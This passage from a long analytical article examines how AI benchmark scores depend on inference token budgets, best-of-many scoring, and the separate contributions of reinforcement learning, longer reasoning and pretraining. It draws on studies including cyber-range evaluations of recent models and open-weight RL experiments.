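TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the cap was just 1.4 times the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose more on TerminalBench than on HLE, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large as usual made almost no difference. The starting budget matters as much on the software benchmarks taken together. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises performance on them by about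 25%.

Models also varied widely around these averages. On FrontierMath, the average was 11.7 points, with a spread of 11.0. The two oldest models tested on it levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The FrontierMath results are also the weakest evidence, because they cover only 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

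HealthBench's flat curve could mean that the answers depend on knowledge a model either has or lacks. It could also come from the grading or from a scaffold that gave the models nothing useful to do with more tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested a single, deliberately simple scaffold, so a flat curve in their study shows that extra tokens stopped improving results with that scaffold.

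### What newer models did with the tokens

A newer model may score higher at the same budget because it solves tasks that earlier models couldn't, solves familiar tasks more reliably, or uses fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues estimated all three. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens per solution. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest at average difficulty, with the efficiency coefficients converted into percentages.

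| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber challenges | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

They conclude that reach and reliability account for most of the generational gains. The cyber challenges fit this conclusion less well, because the newest model needed only a quarter as many tokens per solution. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so the researchers repeated the calculation for the 27 challenges that every model had solved and found that the newest model still used about 60% fewer tokens.

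Their conclusion depends partly on the size of the budgets. At a cap of 50 million tokens, a model that solves a challenge with 1 million tokens instead of 4 million gets no extra credit, because both solutions fit under the cap. The score at the cap depends only on how many tasks the model can solve and how often it succeeds. Efficiency raises scores at the small-budget end of the curve, where a less efficient model would have run out of tokens. An evaluator who tested only small budgets would therefore attribute more of the same improvement to efficiency.

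AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Forecasters also need to know whether newer models gain more from each tenfold increase in budget, or whether their curves are higher by the same amount at every budget, which would mean there is no interaction between model and budget. AISI reports that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute, and that estimates of how fast the frontier moves therefore depend on the budget. In contrast, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by a governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the curves shift upwards over time and the largest useful budget grows, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

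McFadyen and colleagues found support for AISI on some benchmarks and for MIRI on others. They calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the steepness of a model's curve and its release date. It was 0.94 on the short cyber challenges, 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or more in either direction comes up by chance about one time in seven. The evidence that newer models have steeper curves is strong for the cyber challenges, where ten models were tested, and weak elsewhere.

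### Feedback and the best of many answers

Oracle feedback had its largest effect on HLE. The models' first answers were right about a quarter of the time. After repeated submissions without feedback, about a third of the attempts contained a correct answer, and with feedback about half did. The difference was smaller on the other benchmarks, and on three of the five, feedback had no clear effect on whether an attempt eventually succeeded.

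Someone who asks a model a specialist question usually has no oracle to say which answers are wrong, because they don't know the answer themselves. Oracle feedback, like the perfect checker that pass@k assumes, is realistic mainly where a program can grade the work. McFadyen and colleagues removed HLE's multiple-choice questions from their test because a model with unlimited submissions could have found the answer by elimination.

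The attempts without feedback were also scored generously. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the final one was wrong. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models tended to reach a good answer and then make it worse. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small pilot, having a language model pick one of the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

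HealthBench also has noisy grading. McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader with two stronger models and found errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. The errors went in both directions about equally often, and the researchers argue that they should cancel out. They do in an average, but not when only the highest score counts, because that score tends to belong to an answer the grader overrated. If the errors were independent, the highest of three scores for equally good answers would be 0.2 too high on average. The real errors clustered on particular questions, which makes the bias smaller, but some of the apparent benefit of repeated submissions on HealthBench probably comes from grading errors. HLE doesn't have this problem, because the same grader wrongly accepted just 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers.

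A curve of cumulative success can't fall, because an attempt keeps its credit once it has succeeded. It therefore hides cases where further thinking makes the answer worse. The HealthBench results contain such cases, and in *Reasoning Cache*, forced continuation lowered a small model's score on a science benchmark. To detect these declines, an evaluator has to score the answer the model would give at each budget, which produces a curve that can fall.

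The curves are higher than the score a user without a checker would get from one final answer, so estimating what an ordinary customer would get requires the score for the final submission. The curves may still be lower than what a determined team could achieve with a better scaffold.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The same budget can allow one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt that used the whole budget with ten independent attempts that each had a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. At the full cap, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 points on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

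Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On HealthBench, ten attempts overtook one at a total budget of roughly 23,000 tokens, and on HLE at about 219,000. On SWE-Bench Pro, this took between 23 and 30 million tokens, or 2 to 3 million per attempt. A software agent has to read the existing code before it can change anything, and each independent attempt repeats that work.

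On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, even though the scoring assumed a perfect checker that would pick out any correct answer among the ten. An evaluator who had settled on ten short attempts when Opus 4 and GPT-5 were current would now underestimate the newer models on this benchmark.

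Without a checker, some procedure has to choose among the ten answers, such as the majority vote that OpenAI used with o1. In an early example from the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped improving before 100 samples. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models, describes parallel methods in the slides as faster but less compute-efficient than a long chain of thought. The HLE and HealthBench results, which seem to contradict him on efficiency, assume that somebody can recognise the right answer.

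### Budgets of 100 million tokens and more

The largest budgets in these studies went to tasks that would take a person many hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, at several budgets on two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where evaluators can safely measure how far a model gets through a long sequence of steps. On one range, The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

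| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | at most 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | at most 15.6 |

The right-hand column applies the largest reported gain to both models, so its values are upper limits, not measurements. Even so, the new model with the small budget is far ahead of the old one with the large budget. Eighteen months of model development multiplied the score by 5.8 at a fixed budget, while a tenfold increase in budget multiplied it by no more than 1.6. That increase adds at most one step for GPT-4o but could add almost six for Opus 4.6. A forecaster who measured the gain in steps on the old model and applied it to the new one could therefore be badly wrong.

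The steps differ in difficulty, so the number completed is an imperfect measure of progress. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers estimated a human expert would need for the whole range. On the second range, which simulates an industrial control system, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

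The curves in that study had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues tested a partly different set of five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at that budget. The oldest model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, got stuck early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high average. A curve can therefore be flat because the model is weak or because it has little left to gain, and the height of the curve shows which.

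Later tests on the same range show how uncertain these figures are. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much in almost a fifth of such comparisons. The newer version's completion of the second range in 3 of 10 attempts is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

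MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, extends the measurement to larger budgets, giving most attempts 1 billion tokens and no time limit. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a model has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an unaided engineer weeks or months.

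Many software benchmarks stop a model after it has spent between $1 and $10 on a task. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate, at 56%, but no model solved the most complex tasks. AI agents generally need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a $10 cap would have hidden success on the long tasks first.

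The models had probably seen many of these programs during pretraining, because the originals are open source. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and had failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. This matters for attribution because a recalled program would be a pretraining gain that shows up only when the model has enough tokens to write the program out.

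At this scale, token counts leave out other costs. METR recommends including everything the work requires, such as the price of running experiments. It followed this approach in July 2026, when it gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already heavily optimised. It then looked for the spending level at which a model's improvement stopped matching what a human would achieve with the same money. Beyond that level, additional money did more when spent on people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives estimates between $0 and $3,300, though the human side of the comparison was very uncertain. A test that stopped at $100 per run would have missed this level for the strongest models.

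### Comparing models at their maximum settings

Developers often publish one score per model, taken at its highest effort setting. This compares models at their best, but their highest settings can use very different amounts of compute. Suppose two models both gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and the newer one is 10 points better at every budget. If the newer model's highest setting uses a third as many tokens as the older model's, the two published scores are almost identical and hide the improvement. If it uses ten times as many, the published gain is 30 points, 20 of which come from the larger budget.

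Brown describes a case of the first kind in the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some of its published benchmark scores were only a few percentage points above GPT-5.4's, and for a few hours people doubted that the model was much better. According to Brown, GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer at its maximum setting, and GPT-5.5 is substantially better when both models think for the same amount of time.

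Brown works for the company that made both models, and he gives no token counts in the interview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* offers some outside support. It lists average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for GPT-5.4 on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. The 19-point gap is much larger than those that caused the doubts. But GPT-5.5 may have improved more at cyber tasks than at other things, so this result doesn't show that unequal thinking time kept the published scores close together.

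Brown would rather set an explicit budget in tokens, money or time, or plot the whole curve of score against budget, than follow the usual suggestion of letting both models think until their scores stop rising. METR notes that the plateau score is undefined if the curve never levels off, and Brown says that with a reasonable scaffold current models can work productively for weeks on some benchmarks. In the abstract of his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown extends the argument to safety tests, where a single score can hide what a model would do with a large budget.

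The opposite error is easy to produce on purpose. Brown describes a scaffold that runs a model five times and submits the best response. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each benchmark problem on each attempt, and a perfect judge picks the answer, its score rises from 40% to 92% without any change to the model. Comparing the new score with a competitor's single-attempt score would overstate the improvement.

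Product names can hide a change in inference budget. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses parallel inference compute. The difference between GPT-5.5 Pro's score and GPT-5.4's therefore reflects both a change of model and a change in parallel compute. Comparing GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-5.5 isolates the effect of the setting, and comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 at equal budgets isolates the effect of the model.

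## Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking

If a reasoning model has a capability curve, an analyst can compare that curve with the score of the older model from which the developer probably built it. This is the paired-model method. The analyst plots the reasoning model's score at several thinking budgets against the tokens it used, draws a trend line through the points, and finds the height of the line at the number of tokens the older model used. The gap between the line and the older model's score is the effect of RL, because both models are using the same number of tokens there. The rest of the gain is the effect of longer thinking:

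RL effect = R(t0) − B(t0)

effect of longer thinking = R(t1) − R(t0)

Here B is the older model's score, R is the reasoning model's score, t0 is the number of tokens the older model uses per question, and t1 is the number the reasoning model uses at its highest setting.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, suits this method because users can switch its extended thinking on or off and limit the number of thinking tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the same model runs in both modes, and its accuracy on mathematics questions rises with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. Two analyses from 2025 compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One attributed about half of the improvement to RL, and the other attributed much less.

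### The gain as a multiple of training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI asked in August 2025 how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They started with OpenAI's GPT series and fitted an S-shaped curve f that gives a benchmark score for each amount of training compute. They then took o1's score at high effort, used the curve in reverse to find the training compute that would produce the same score without reasoning training, and divided by the training compute of GPT-4o:

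CEG = f⁻¹(reasoning model's score) / older model's training compute

On GPQA Diamond, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9, meaning GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1. Across the OpenAI and Claude pairs and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

For Claude, Ho and Berg could also separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking time. They calculated one CEG for the step from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and a larger one for the step to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives the factor that comes from thinking, which was roughly equal to the smaller CEG. If the total gain were 10, for example, each factor would be about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

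They call these estimates highly uncertain. The curve treats training compute as the only difference between successive GPT models, although training methods also improved. This overstates the effect of compute, which could make the CEG too low. Even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet also produced two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and turning it on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

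### The gain in percentage points

*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) starts from those extra tokens. It applies the paired-model method to three benchmarks, using Epoch AI's data on the same two Claude models.

| Benchmark | RL effect (points) | Longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
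| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard school-competition problems, the 28 points required about 30 times as many tokens per question. Ord concludes that most of the gain from training reasoning models with RL has come from the longer thinking that RL makes possible.

Ord attributes 8% to 38% of the gain to RL across three results, whereas Ho and Berg attribute half. On MATH level 5, much of the difference comes from how they treat the tokens used with thinking off. Ho and Berg credit training with 3.7 Sonnet's entire gain over 3.5 Sonnet in that mode. But a 28-point gain from a 30-fold increase in tokens is about 19 points per tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as much is worth roughly 6 to 9 points by itself. Adding these to Ord's 6 points for training gives 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%. Ord's treatment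 of these tokens is better for anyone interested in cost, because customers pay for them whether or not the developer labels them as thinking.

The rest of the difference comes from the units. Suppose reasoning training and longer thinking are each worth the same multiple of training compute, and each raises a model's log-odds of success by one. Starting from 5%, the first step raises the score to about 12.5% and the second to 28%, so the first accounts for only a third of the percentage-point gain. Starting from 50%, the scores rise to 73% and then 88%, and the first step accounts for three-fifths of the gain. Two improvements worth the same amount of compute can therefore contribute almost any share of the percentage points, depending on the difficulty of the benchmark.

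Three benchmarks in mathematics and science are also a narrow basis for a general claim. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 points on most of the others. They barely improved on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken and on one test of creative writing. A gain that close to zero can't be meaningfully divided between reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

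### How close the older model is to the base

Both analyses assume that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This seems not quite right, because 3.7 Sonnet was also trained at some stage on newer text. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives training data cutoffs of April 2024 for 3.5 Sonnet and November 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord argues that an improved base model would only strengthen his conclusion, because some of the apparent RL effect would then come from the base model. That is true of the 6 points on MATH level 5. But an improved base model might also gain more from each extra token, in which case some of the 28 points also depend on pretraining.

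The older model was not strictly a base model either. Anthropic had already used RL to train 3.5 Sonnet to follow a set of written principles, so the comparison measures the effect of additional RL for reasoning. Anthropic could make a closer comparison using snapshots of 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* lists six that went through safety testing, including an early one with minimal fine-tuning, and Anthropic ran each with thinking on and off where possible. Scores for that early snapshot on Ord's three benchmarks would remove much of the doubt about the base model.

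### Reading the curve at a small budget

The estimate of the RL effect depends on the reasoning model's score at the older model's token count, where the curve is least reliable. 3.7 Sonnet uses more tokens than its predecessor even with thinking off, so the analyst has to extrapolate the curve to token counts below those in the data.

Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-8B, which also has a thinking switch, shows how badly this can fail. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that it scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with thinking on, using 11,394 tokens per problem, and 24% with thinking off, using 4,062. The switch only partly suppresses reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model without a thinking mode, used 1,729 tokens on AIME, and that Qwen3-8B with thinking off wrote 2.7 times as much. Extending a straight line through the two Qwen3-8B scores,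 plotted against the logarithm of tokens, gives an impossible score of about −8% at 1,729 tokens.

Curves of score against thinking budget also bend near the top. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an open-weight model's scores at five thinking budgets on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
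| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

The first doubling adds about 6 points and the last adds less than 1. A straight line through the scores at 4,000 and 16,000 tokens would predict nearly 69% at 1,024 tokens, which is 7 points too high. Relying on that line would overstate the RL effect by the same 7 points, more than the entire RL effect Ord estimates on MATH level 5. Ord accepts that a straight line fits poorly for mock AIME, where scores approach a limit, and also tried S-shaped curves. With those curves, the RL effect was still much smaller than the effect of longer thinking.

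Even a direct measurement at a small budget depends on how the evaluator enforces the budget. The Skywork model scored 61.6% at about 1,000 tokens with thinking on, but 68.9% with thinking off. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, tested this effect on a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They either let the model think until it reached the limit and then made it answer, or inserted a short statement that it had finished thinking, so that it went straight to writing out a solution. At about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, an American school mathematics competition, the model scored 28.9% when they cut off its thinking and 51.3% when they skipped it. At around 3,500 tokens, however, thinking gave better single answers.

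The 22-point difference comes entirely from the method of limiting tokens, and it would change the estimated RL effect by the same amount. The higher score is fairer to use, because the older model wrote its short answers normally, without being interrupted.

The horizontal axis should show the tokens a model used, which can be far fewer than its limit. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of their budgets. Most of their gain came from switching reasoning on, and raising the budget after that added little.

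### What the older model could do with more tokens

The paired-model method uses three of the four scores in a two-by-two comparison, leaving out B(t1), the older model's score with as much inference compute as the reasoning model. Because it changes the model first and the inference budget second, it attributes the whole interaction between them to longer thinking.

On MATH level 5, if the older model would gain x points from a 30-fold increase in compute, the full breakdown of the 34 points is

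RL alone = 6

inference compute alone = x

interaction = 28 − x

If x is zero, the extra tokens add nothing without RL. Counting the extra tokens first then credits RL with all 34 points, while counting RL first credits it with only 18% of them. Averaging the two orders gives RL 20 points, or 59%. If x is 10, the interaction is still 18 points, more than the separate gains from RL and inference compute combined.

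The strongest reply to the claim that the gains come mostly from inference is that RL taught the model to use long reasoning, so the benefit of that reasoning is partly a benefit of RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), written in response to Ord, agrees that RL raises scores largely by making longer outputs productive. It adds that RL also enables tasks that the earlier model could not complete with any amount of inference compute. On those tasks B is zero at every budget, so a gain that also needs long outputs is entirely interaction. Ord also says that RL makes the extra inference useful. He and Epoch AI disagree less about the mechanism than about how long the extra cost will last.

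A different kind of task provides some evidence about x for the Claude pair. Anthropic published a chart of both models' scores on OSWorld, where a model operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard, against the number of steps allowed. Both start at about the same level and improve as the limit rises, but 3.7 Sonnet improves faster. This supports a positive interaction, but it doesn't give the interaction's size on mathematics questions, because the chart measures actions rather than thinking tokens.

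An evaluator could measure x by having the older model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, a method called majority voting. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared several ways of using extra inference compute on MATH, AIME and GPQA. Majority voting did better than revising answers in sequence or picking the answer a grader scored highest, both for models with reasoning training and for those without. Majority voting also raises the reasoning model's score, so the evaluator should use it for both models.

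Forcing a model to continue thinking is a less promising way to measure x. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a small reasoning model's AIME accuracy fell steadily as forced continuation raised its average thinking from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. The model reopened steps it had already got right. *Reasoning Cache* found modest gains on mathematics when it forced a non-reasoning model to continue, so the effect probably depends on whether the model already checks its own work.

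More elaborate sampling has mixed results. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their RL-trained versions under many sampling and search methods. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, none of 24 sampling methods let the base model match the RL model when both had up to four attempts. With 16 attempts, 13 of the methods did. These are pass@k scores, so they assume a perfect checker. On AIME, the base model's scores were too low for a useful comparison.

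### Pairs with open weights

Researchers who have the checkpoints from before and after RL know which model was the base. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on mathematics and tested it before and after on 120 AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% and doubled the average answer length from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens.

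They then looked for the smallest change to the base model's output that would recover the gain. At each step, both models ranked the possible next tokens. The base model generated the token as usual when their first choices matched, and when they differed, the researchers used the RL model's choice instead.

| What writes the answer | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first token | 13.2% |
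| Base model, with "Alright" and its own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's first choice wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

In the fourth row, the RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, yet this recovered 90.5% of the gain. The answers also grew to 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the RL model's. The few tokens from the RL model made the base model reason for longer and more accurately, so in this experiment the RL effect and the length effect have a common cause.

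In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra inference compute could replace RL. They used power sampling, which repeatedly regenerates parts of an answer to find text with a higher overall probability under the base model. This takes much more compute than writing one answer. Power sampling added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so x is close to zero for this method on hard problems.

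*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from an intervention that uses less compute, which is to fix the first two tokens of every answer and leave the rest to the base model. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop with a blank line and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. RL made these openings far more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65.

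Longer answers explain only part of this improvement. Olmo's average answer grew from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those starting with "Okay" and scored lower than using no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers to the same length, those starting with "Okay" already scored higher at 1,000 tokens.

For the paired-model method, the Olmo result means that B(t0) depends heavily on how the evaluator prompts the base model. RL adds 33 points on MATH-500 when the base model chooses its own opening, but nothing when its first two tokens are fixed. The base model had probably learned the behaviour these tokens trigger from its mid-training data, in which "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used a smaller model, harder problems and a token limit about a quarter as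 high, a single opening word recovered only 35% of the RL gain.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, ran a controlled comparison without RL. One teacher model answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. The researchers then trained two copies of each student model, one on each set of answers, at five sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. At 14 billion, training on the reasoning answers raised the average score on open-ended mathematics from 53.6% to 74.7%.

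The reasoning students also wrote 7 to 15 times as much. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal inference compute, so the students without reasoning could be larger, the advantage disappeared in most cases. It remained only on open-ended tasks, for models with at least 7 billion parameters. This supports Ord's view that much of the gain at a fixed model size depends on the extra tokens.

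These experiments don't give a single updated split, because each changes something different. They all show that longer output contributes a great deal, and that extra length without the right behaviour contributes little. This supports reporting a large interaction between length and behaviour rather than repeating "half" or "mostly".

The evidence on whether the split has shifted in frontier models is indirect. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used roughly 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million in December. In a paired comparison of the two models, performance that required long thinking in April would count as a gain from the newer model. But the models also differ in pretraining and probably in size, so RL can't explain the whole reduction in tokens.

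Tests without any written reasoning suggest that thinking in text remains important. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and made each one answer without reasoning first. The time horizon without reasoning doubled about every 373 days, while METR found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with reasoning allowed. At those rates, about half of the doublings depend on written reasoning. However, the 95% interval for the slower trend, 167 to 691 days, includes the faster one, and the two trends come from different tasks.

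### Running the comparison with both checkpoints

A developer, or a researcher with an open model such as Olmo, can measure all four scores directly. The first checkpoint should be the last one before RL for reasoning began, and the second should come from the same run, so that both have the same pretraining data.

The base model then needs a fair prompt. Wang and colleagues chose their openings without looking at correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was likely to produce, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. The evaluator can use the same procedure and test the base model with and without the chosen opening. The difference measures how much of the RL effect a better prompt can replace.

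The evaluator should test both checkpoints on the same problems at token limits that double from about 1,000 up to the longest the RL model uses. *Mid-Think* (2026) describes a way to get many points on the curve of score against token limit with little compute. The evaluator records a full chain of reasoning, keeps a chosen fraction of it, and tests the model with that fraction. At the small limits, the evaluator should also run the RL model with its thinking skipped and keep the better of the two scores.

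The evaluator can measure the base model at large budgets by matching the RL model's total tokens. If the RL model uses 64,000 tokens in one chain, the base model can produce 16 answers of 4,000 tokens each and submit the most common one. The evaluator should also try voting with the RL model, because one long chain may not be its best use of the budget. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that as answers got longer, the accuracy of single answers could level off or fall while the accuracy of the most common answer kept improving.

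An evaluator who measures B and R at both t0 and t1 can report separate numbers for the effect of RL alone, the effect of inference compute alone and their interaction, ideally in log-odds as well as points.

Repeating the measurement at several checkpoints during RL would show whether ten times as much RL moves the curve up, moves it to the left or makes it steeper, which Ord considers a more important question than the original split. The evaluator needs to record answer length at every checkpoint, because RL can also lengthen answers. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), raising the length limit during RL from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens increased the average response from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 training steps. Accuracy on AIME rose from 55% to 62% over the same steps, and someone who plotted accuracy only against training steps would attribute all 7 points to more RL.

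The number of problems limits the precision of these estimates. Zhang and colleagues used 120 problems with 16 answers to each, and the 95% interval around their estimate of 90.5% still ran from 77% to 109%. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a split based on a single exam would be far less certain.

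## Separating the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning

Testing a model before and after RL shows what RL did for one base model. A new generation usually has a new base model too, and the same RL may do more or less for it, so separating the two effects requires varying both. Ideally, an experimenter would start with several base models trained with the same methods on the same kind of data, but differing in size or amount of training text. Each would go through several amounts of RL, including none, and every resulting model would be tested on the same tasks at the same inference budgets. Four base models, four amounts of RL and four budgets would give 64 scores. These would show how much ten times more RL adds to each base model, how much ten times more pretraining adds at each level of RL, and how both effects change with the inference budget.

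Each base model needs its own complete training run, because a snapshot from a longer run is a poor substitute. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) compared a snapshot taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with a model trained on 40 billion tokens from start to finish. After identical fine-tuning, the snapshot solved 9% of the easiest problems in the MATH benchmark within 16 attempts, while the model with the complete run solved 18%. Training runs normally end with smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, and the snapshot was taken before that phase.

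### Experiments on small models

Running the whole grid at frontier scale would be far too expensive, but researchers have run large parts of it on small models. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* come closest. The researchers pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic examples of reasoning, and then applied RL to puzzles with a single best move at each step. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and the results for single attempts fit a simple law:

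score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log10(RL compute / reference compute)

Models with a lower pretraining loss score higher after RL. At the largest amount of RL, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.99. Each tenfold increase in RL adds g points to the score, and g rises with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Pretraining therefore both raises the score and makes RL more productive. An analyst who splits a gain between pretraining and RL has to decide which one to credit for the increase in g.

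The best division of compute also shifted. For the model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The fitted law puts the best share at about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. The largest budget was 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier training run, so these percentages don't show how a frontier developer should divide its compute. The researchers found the same pattern outside chess, in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text and tested after 14 different amounts of pretraining.

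The EvoLM suite contains more than 100 language models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for five of them, before and after RL. All five had the same continued training on 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
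| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
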